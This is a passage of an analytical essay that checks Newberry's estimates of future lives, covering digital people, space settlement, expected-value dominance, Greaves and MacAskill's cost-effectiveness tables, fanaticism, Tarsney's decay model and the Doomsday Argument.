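Newberry avoids this problem by starting from the brain's power consumption, which is well measured, rather than from a guess about its operations. The brain supports a human mind on 20 watts, but this does not prove that a digital computer could, because, as *Embodied Neurocomputation* points out, brains work by analogue, random and biochemical processes rather than discrete arithmetic. However, a digital person need not be a copy of a brain. Newberry suggests that engineers could design minds that waste less energy than an emulation would, and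 Sandberg thinks that machines might do the same mental work with far less energy than a brain, or with far more. Twenty watts is a reasonable central guess, but the true figure could easily be several orders of magnitude higher or lower.

### From capable AI to digital people

Newberry cites surveys about human-level AI to argue that digital people deserve more than a negligible credence. In a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, the average forecast was a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. He also says that only 16.5% of experts in an earlier survey thought AI would never reach human level, but he concedes in a footnote that these respondents had simply named no year by which they were 90% sure it would. Expected dates have since moved closer. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) cites forecasts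 that artificial general intelligence might arrive within the next few years.

However, a capable AI need not be a person. Newberry recognises this and calls digital people "somewhat less likely" than general AI, without saying how much less.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy, cognitive science or forecasting. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human, so their definition is close to Newberry's "life". The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create them. The median probability of their creation was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

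Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Still, they cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and the American public also put the 50% mark at 2050. Lowering the credence from 73% to 10% would reduce Newberry's expected number of digital lives by less than one order of magnitude. How many digital people would exist is much more uncertain than whether any will.

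Respondents expected fast growth at first. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, their median forecast was that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Shiller's estimates are lower, but he uses a different method and definition. He counts AI systems that show enough of five traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. He takes no position on whether these systems are conscious, which makes them easier to count, but some might have no moral standing and so would not belong in Newberry's total.

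Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. For the first, he considers possible uses, such as virtual friends, tutors, robot pets and office workers, and estimates how many customers each might attract. The median is about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 870 million in 2045. For the second, he projects the supply of AI chips and assumes that a small share of their computing power runs digital minds. He uses a small language model, Llama-2 7B, as the benchmark for what one mind requires. If the share is 0.01% and chip supply grows moderately, there would be 44 million digital minds in 2030 and 2.2 billion in 2045. If the share is 0.1% and growth is more optimistic, there would be 250 billion in 2045.

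Shiller's counts of digital minds can't be compared directly with human lives, because he counts each relationship or role as a separate mind, even if one model on one set of chips plays a hundred of them. He also expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week, which adds up to less than four years of running time over a century.

Shiller expects demand, not computing power, to limit the number of digital minds. People already use AI to write code and answer questions without giving it lasting goals or a personality, and specialised tools with a few agents in charge might do most of the remaining work. If digital minds exist mainly to keep people company, their number will depend on the number of humans. This is a serious problem for an estimate that assumes every region fills to its carrying capacity. However, Shiller's projections stop at 2050 and assume that digital minds serve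 existing human needs. Digital people who could choose to have descendants might copy themselves as fast as anyone could build computers.

### Whether digital people and space settlement are independent

Newberry calls it highly conservative to treat digital people and space settlement as independent, because digital people would make settlement easier, just as uncrewed missions are simpler than crewed ones.

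There are good reasons to expect space settlement and digital minds to be connected. Bostrom and colleagues think that superintelligent AI would make advanced space settlement possible within some years, including self-replicating probes that travel between galaxies. Centauri Dreams' *Dreaming of von Neumann* (2008) describes how such probes could build receivers at their destinations, so that uploaded people could follow as data at the speed of light. This would avoid the difficulty of getting biological people there.

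But the connection between digital people and space settlement can raise the estimate only a little. Suppose someone gives digital people a 73% chance of ever existing and settlement of the galaxy a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 7.3%. If the galaxy is never settled without digital people, the chance of both is 10%, about 1.4 times as high. The 10% already includes futures in which AI makes settlement possible, so adding a bonus for that would count those futures twice.

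A negative connection between digital people and space settlement could reduce the chance of a galaxy full of digital people to zero, even with the same two credences. That could happen if the AI needed to create digital people usually destroyed civilisation before it spread, or if only societies that had chosen to use unconscious machines settled space. Bostrom and colleagues say that the risk of human extinction from superintelligence might not be very small. Such a complete conflict seems unlikely, and the case for a positive connection is stronger. Even so, independence is a convenient middle assumption rather than a highly conservative one.

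## How the largest scenarios dominate the expected value

Newberry's totals span about forty orders of magnitude. The expected number of lives multiplies each total by its credence, so a scenario that is 10^40 times larger than another contributes more to the sum unless it is also at least 10^40 times less likely. A credence of 10^-40 in a reachable universe full of digital people adds

10^-40 × 10^54 = 10^14 expected lives

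which is as much as certainty of the Earth-bound baseline. A probability of 10^-40 is roughly the chance of tossing a fair coin 133 times and getting heads every time.

The same thing happens with ordinary credences. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that humanity stays on Earth, a 9% chance that it fills only the Solar System, a 0.9% chance that it stops at the Milky Way and a 0.1% chance that it settles the affectable universe. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that digital people will ever exist, and if they do, she uses the digital total in Newberry's table for each region. The affectable universe with digital people then contributes 0.001 × 0.1 × 10^54 = 10^50 lives. All the other scenarios together contribute about 2 × 10^42, or one part in 50 million. Dividing the other 99.9% differently between the smaller regions would make practically no difference to the total.

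### The headline of 10^30 lives

Newberry's overall estimate of 10^30 is hard to reconcile with his table. The last two columns of the table below show the credence each scenario would need to add 10^14 or 10^30 expected lives on its own.

| Scenario | Total lives | Credence that adds 10^14 | Credence that adds 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^-13 | impossible |
| Solar System, digital | 10^30 | 10^-16 | 1 |
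| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^-22 | 10^-6 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^45 | 10^-31 | 10^-15 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^-31 | 10^-15 |
| Affectable universe, digital | 10^54 | 10^-40 | 10^-24 |

An expected number of 10^30 lives therefore requires a credence of at most 10^-24 in the bottom row, about the chance of 80 coin flips all landing heads. It also requires a credence of at most one in a million that biological people fill the Milky Way, or one in 50 billion with the corrected total of 5 × 10^40. But Newberry argues that it is overconfident to believe humanity will never leave the Solar System, and unduly sceptical to consider intergalactic travel close to impossible. Someone who agrees with him could still doubt that settlement will happen, but would have to give it a probability above 10^-24.

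Newberry does not state his credences, so we can only guess how he arrived at 10^30. It equals his total for the Solar System with digital people, which he may have treated as a central case. It could also be a median, since someone who thinks there is a slightly better than even chance of at least that many lives would have a median of about 10^30, however large the largest scenarios are. A central case or a median would be reasonable to report, but it would not be the expected number of lives. Given his table, 10^30 works better as a cautious lower bound than as a best estimate.

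### The "extremely conservative reader"

Newberry gives the example of an imaginary sceptic who assigns a credence of 10^-4 to settlement of the Solar System and zero to anything larger. She expects a trillionth of future resources to support digital people, who are 10^9 times as efficient as biological ones. Newberry reports that even she should expect 10^28 future lives.

The stated inputs give a much lower number. The Solar System contributes 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23 biological lives, beside which the Earth's 10^14 are negligible. Digital people multiply this by

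1 − 10^-12 + 10^-12 × 10^9 ≈ 1.001

so the answer is still 10^23. Raising her credence in settlement would not close the gap, because even certainty would give only 10^27.

If Newberry had entered 10^-4 for both the digital share and the credence in the Solar System scenario, the multiplier would be 10^5 and the total 10^28, exactly the reported figure. Another possibility is that one of the model's cells holds a very wide range, whose average can be far above its midpoint. But for the average to be 10^5 times the midpoint, a lognormal distribution would need a 90% range of about seven orders of magnitude, and Newberry's range for how long a Solar System civilisation lasts covers less than four orders of magnitude.

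The example still supports his point, since 10^23 is a billion times the Earth-bound baseline. However, the sceptic is less cautious than she looks, because her credence of exactly zero in settling the galaxy is extreme and keeps her total down. If she gave settling the Milky Way even one chance in ten trillion, its biological population alone would double her total.

### Three estimates and four ways to spend $100

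Greaves and MacAskill use six of Newberry's rows: the Earth, the Solar System and the Milky Way, each with and without digital life. They repeat his mistaken capacity for the Milky Way. They leave out the affectable universe, noting only that the numbers get dramatically larger if humanity can settle other galaxies.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses three estimates of the expected number of future beings, all far below Newberry's largest totals. The main estimate is 10^24, which the paper treats as a minimum for any reasonable view. It corresponds to a credence of one in a thousand in the Solar System scenario without digital people, or one in a trillion in the Milky Way scenario without them. The low estimate is 10^18, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in the Solar System scenario and zero in anything larger. The restricted estimate is 10^14, the Earth-bound baseline.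 These choices protect the argument from most of Newberry's errors. For example, correcting the Milky Way total only lowers the credence needed to reach 10^24.

They compare ways of spending money by multiplying the expected number of future lives by the reduction in extinction risk that $100 buys. Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The last column adds the number of future lives at which each kind of spending would match bednets.

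| Lives saved per $100 | If 10^24 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^14 | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – |

With 10^14 future lives, asteroid detection falls short of bednets by a factor of about 900, while pandemic preparedness falls only slightly short. AI safety does 4,000 times better than bednets. The case for it barely depends on Newberry's estimates, because it would match bednets with just 25 billion future lives, which a population of 11 billion would supply in less than three centuries.

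The argument depends on confidence that the money would reduce the risk. For asteroids, Greaves and MacAskill start from an estimated 1 in 150 million chance that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth in the next century. For pandemics, they take an extinction risk of 1 in 22,000 over the same period and assume that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce it by 1%. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would remove at least 1% of that risk. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

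They also work out which assumptions would make AI safety spending the worse option. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, $1 billion reduced that chance by 0.001% of its value, and the future held 10^14 lives, then $100 would save only 0.001 lives. They call this combination unreasonable. If the future held 10^24 lives, the same assumptions about risk and spending would still imply ten million lives saved per $100. Doubts about whether the spending works can therefore decide the matter unless the future is vast, in which case they have almost no effect on the argument.

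The open-access book *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes the argument as a chapter. It is unconfirmed whether the published chapter keeps Newberry's table, the three estimates and the amounts per $100.

### Fanaticism

Many people reject this kind of reasoning when the probabilities get small enough. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times more than the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Fanaticism is the willingness to take such gambles however small the chance of success, provided the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard the problem of fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their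 argument to fail.

Their main reply is that the alternatives may be worse. They rely on work by Beckstead and Thomas, who consider a long series of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit. Each gamble is slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but has a far larger prize. If every step cuts the probability by 1%, about 2,750 steps lead from certainty to one in a trillion. Someone who thinks each gamble is better than the one before, and whose preferences are transitive (if A is better than B and B than C, then A is better than C), must prefer the final gamble to the first. To avoid that, she has to refuse a step somewhere, and at that point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas show that this leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases. It can also make the right choice depend on events that the choice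 does not affect, such as what happens in a distant galaxy.

Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the probabilities are especially small for society as a whole. On their assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive to guard against a 1 in a million risk, which nobody considers fanatical. The comparison is weaker for individuals, since a $10,000 donation would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference, or 1 in 100 billion if the same chance of preventing a catastrophe takes $10 billion, the less favourable figure they use in this passage.

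The seat-belt reply works better for AI than for asteroids. Detecting the remaining large asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion and, by their inputs, would have about a 1 in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction. This makes asteroid detection, their example with the best evidence, the one most open to the charge of fanaticism.

The reply also covers only one of the two small probabilities in the calculation, which are the chance that the spending prevents the catastrophe and the chance that the future that follows is vast. If the 10^24 lives come from a one-in-a-trillion credence in a settled galaxy, the chance that $1 billion both saves humanity and leads to such a galaxy is 10^-5 × 10^-12 = 10^-17. This matters a great deal for asteroid detection but not much for AI safety, because the case for AI safety also works with 10^14 lives.

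### How long a benefit lasts

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, models how far the case depends on such probabilities. He compares two uses of $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, it buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on reducing existential risk, it raises the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years by a small amount *p*. After that, the benefit lasts until some event makes the original spending irrelevant, either because civilisation perishes anyway or because another one would have replaced it. These events arrive at a constant rate *r*, and the expected value of the long-term option is

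*p* ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ *n*(*t*)) *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here *v*ₑ is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, *v*ₛ is the yearly value per settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars that civilisation has reached by time *t*. The last factor, *e*^(−*rt*), is the probability that no such event has happened yet. Settlers who spread in all directions at a steady speed reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, but the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than the volume grows.

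Tarsney deliberately chooses unfavourable inputs. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 × 10^-14. He also assumes only 300 million people per star and settlement at a tenth of the speed of light. The table gives the value of the long-term option as a multiple of the public health option's value.

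| *r* per year | With space settlement | Earth only | Time by which 99% of the value with settlement arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 10,000 years |
| 10^-4 | 3.3 | 0.0001 | 100,000 years |
| 10^-5 | 33,000 | 0.001 | 1 million years |
| 10^-6 | 47 million | 0.01 | 5.6 million years |

With space settlement, the long-term option has the higher expected value if *r* is below about 1 in 7,400 per year. If civilisation stays on Earth, *r* has to be below about 1 in 80 million. A tenfold fall in *r* can raise the value ten-thousandfold, because civilisation then lasts ten times as long and fills a thousand times the volume. The trillions of years in Newberry's scenarios would add to the expected value only if *r* were far lower still. Thorstad doubts that civilisation will survive so long, which is in effect an argument for a high *r*, though Wilkinson, in *How to neglect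 the long term*, finds a 2023 reply by Chappell persuasive.

Nobody knows *r*, so Tarsney asks what small credences in favourable values would do. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that humanity settles space and, if it does, one in a thousand that *r* is a millionth or less. The long-term option then has 47 times the expected value of public health. If we also give a one-in-a-million credence to each star supporting 10^25 lives at a time, through computers that use nearly all its light, the multiple rises to 160 billion. Almost all of that comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a trillion. That probability may be too small to act on, and the figure itself is disputed. A referee for the paper suggested credences as low as 10^-1000 for such dense settlement or for travel at 80% of the speed of light, at which level even 10^54 lives add almost nothing to the expected value.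 Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but concedes that the evidence does not settle it.

He measures how much a choice depends on remote possibilities by removing equal amounts of probability from the best and worst outcomes of each option until the ranking changes. On pessimistic but plausible views, removing 10^-18 or less might be enough to make public health the better choice, while on optimistic views it might take 10^-8 or more. He concludes that the longtermist case is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but may otherwise depend on "a tolerance for Pascalian fanaticism".

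Much of the difference from Greaves and MacAskill comes from *p*. Their AI figures imply that $1 million reduces risk by 10^-8, 500,000 times Tarsney's value. If a gain of that size lasted through the first thousand years, the long-term option would have the higher expected value even without space settlement, with *r* as high as 0.6% per year. With Tarsney's lower value of *p*, it would probably need space settlement to come out ahead.

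### The Doomsday Argument

A different objection targets the credences themselves. About 10^11 people have lived so far. If 10^30 people ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen person would be among the first 10^11 is

10^11 ÷ 10^30 = 10^-19

According to the Doomsday Argument, which Newberry credits to Brandon Carter, we should not believe that we are in such an unusual position, so we should expect far fewer people to come.

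In its Bayesian form, the argument treats our early place in the order of births as evidence. If *N* people ever live, the probability of having any particular place is 1/*N*, so we multiply our credence in each scenario by 1/*N* and rescale the results to sum to 1. Calculating the expected number of people multiplies each credence by *N*, which exactly cancels the 1/*N* and removes the advantage of large scenarios. The expected number becomes the harmonic mean of the totals, in which the smallest scenarios dominate. Someone with equal credences in 2 × 10^11 and 10^54 people would expect 5 × 10^53 people before the adjustment and about 4 × 10^11 after it.

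Newberry first replies that the Doomsday Argument is contentious. He cites the Self-Indication Assumption, on which we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all *possible* observers. A world with more people then offers more chances to exist, which multiplies our credence in it by *N* and, as he says, exactly cancels the 1/*N*. But anyone who accepts the assumption must also favour a theory with a trillion times as many observers by a trillion to one, before looking at any other evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether that is more or less absurd than the Doomsday Argument.

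He also claims that the argument predicts an infinite expected population. In one version, the chance that the final total exceeds *k* times the number of people so far is 1/*k*, and this distribution has an infinite mean. But the mean is infinite only if there is no upper limit to the population, and it grows extremely slowly as the limit rises. Capping the total at Newberry's largest figure of 10^54 gives

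10^11 × (1 + ln 10^43) ≈ 10^13 people

That is a tenth of his Earth-bound baseline, so in any universe with finite resources this reply does little for him.

He also replies that the argument at most sets a starting point, which evidence about extinction rates and space settlement can override. This works against someone who uses birth order *instead* of other evidence. In the Bayesian form, however, birth order is one more piece of evidence, and it has the same effect whether one considers it first or last. To restore the original odds between 10^11 and 10^30 people, the other evidence would have to favour the larger number by an additional factor of 10^19, which is far more support than showing that settlement is physically possible provides.

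So Newberry's defence rests mainly on the chance that the Doomsday Argument is wrong. Even a reader who is 99% sure that the argument succeeds keeps 1% of her original expected number of future lives if she averages over both possibilities, a loss of only two orders of magnitude. It is disputed whether one should average over rules of reasoning in this way, and a critic of fanaticism would again object that an unlikely possibility decides the result because it contains the most people.
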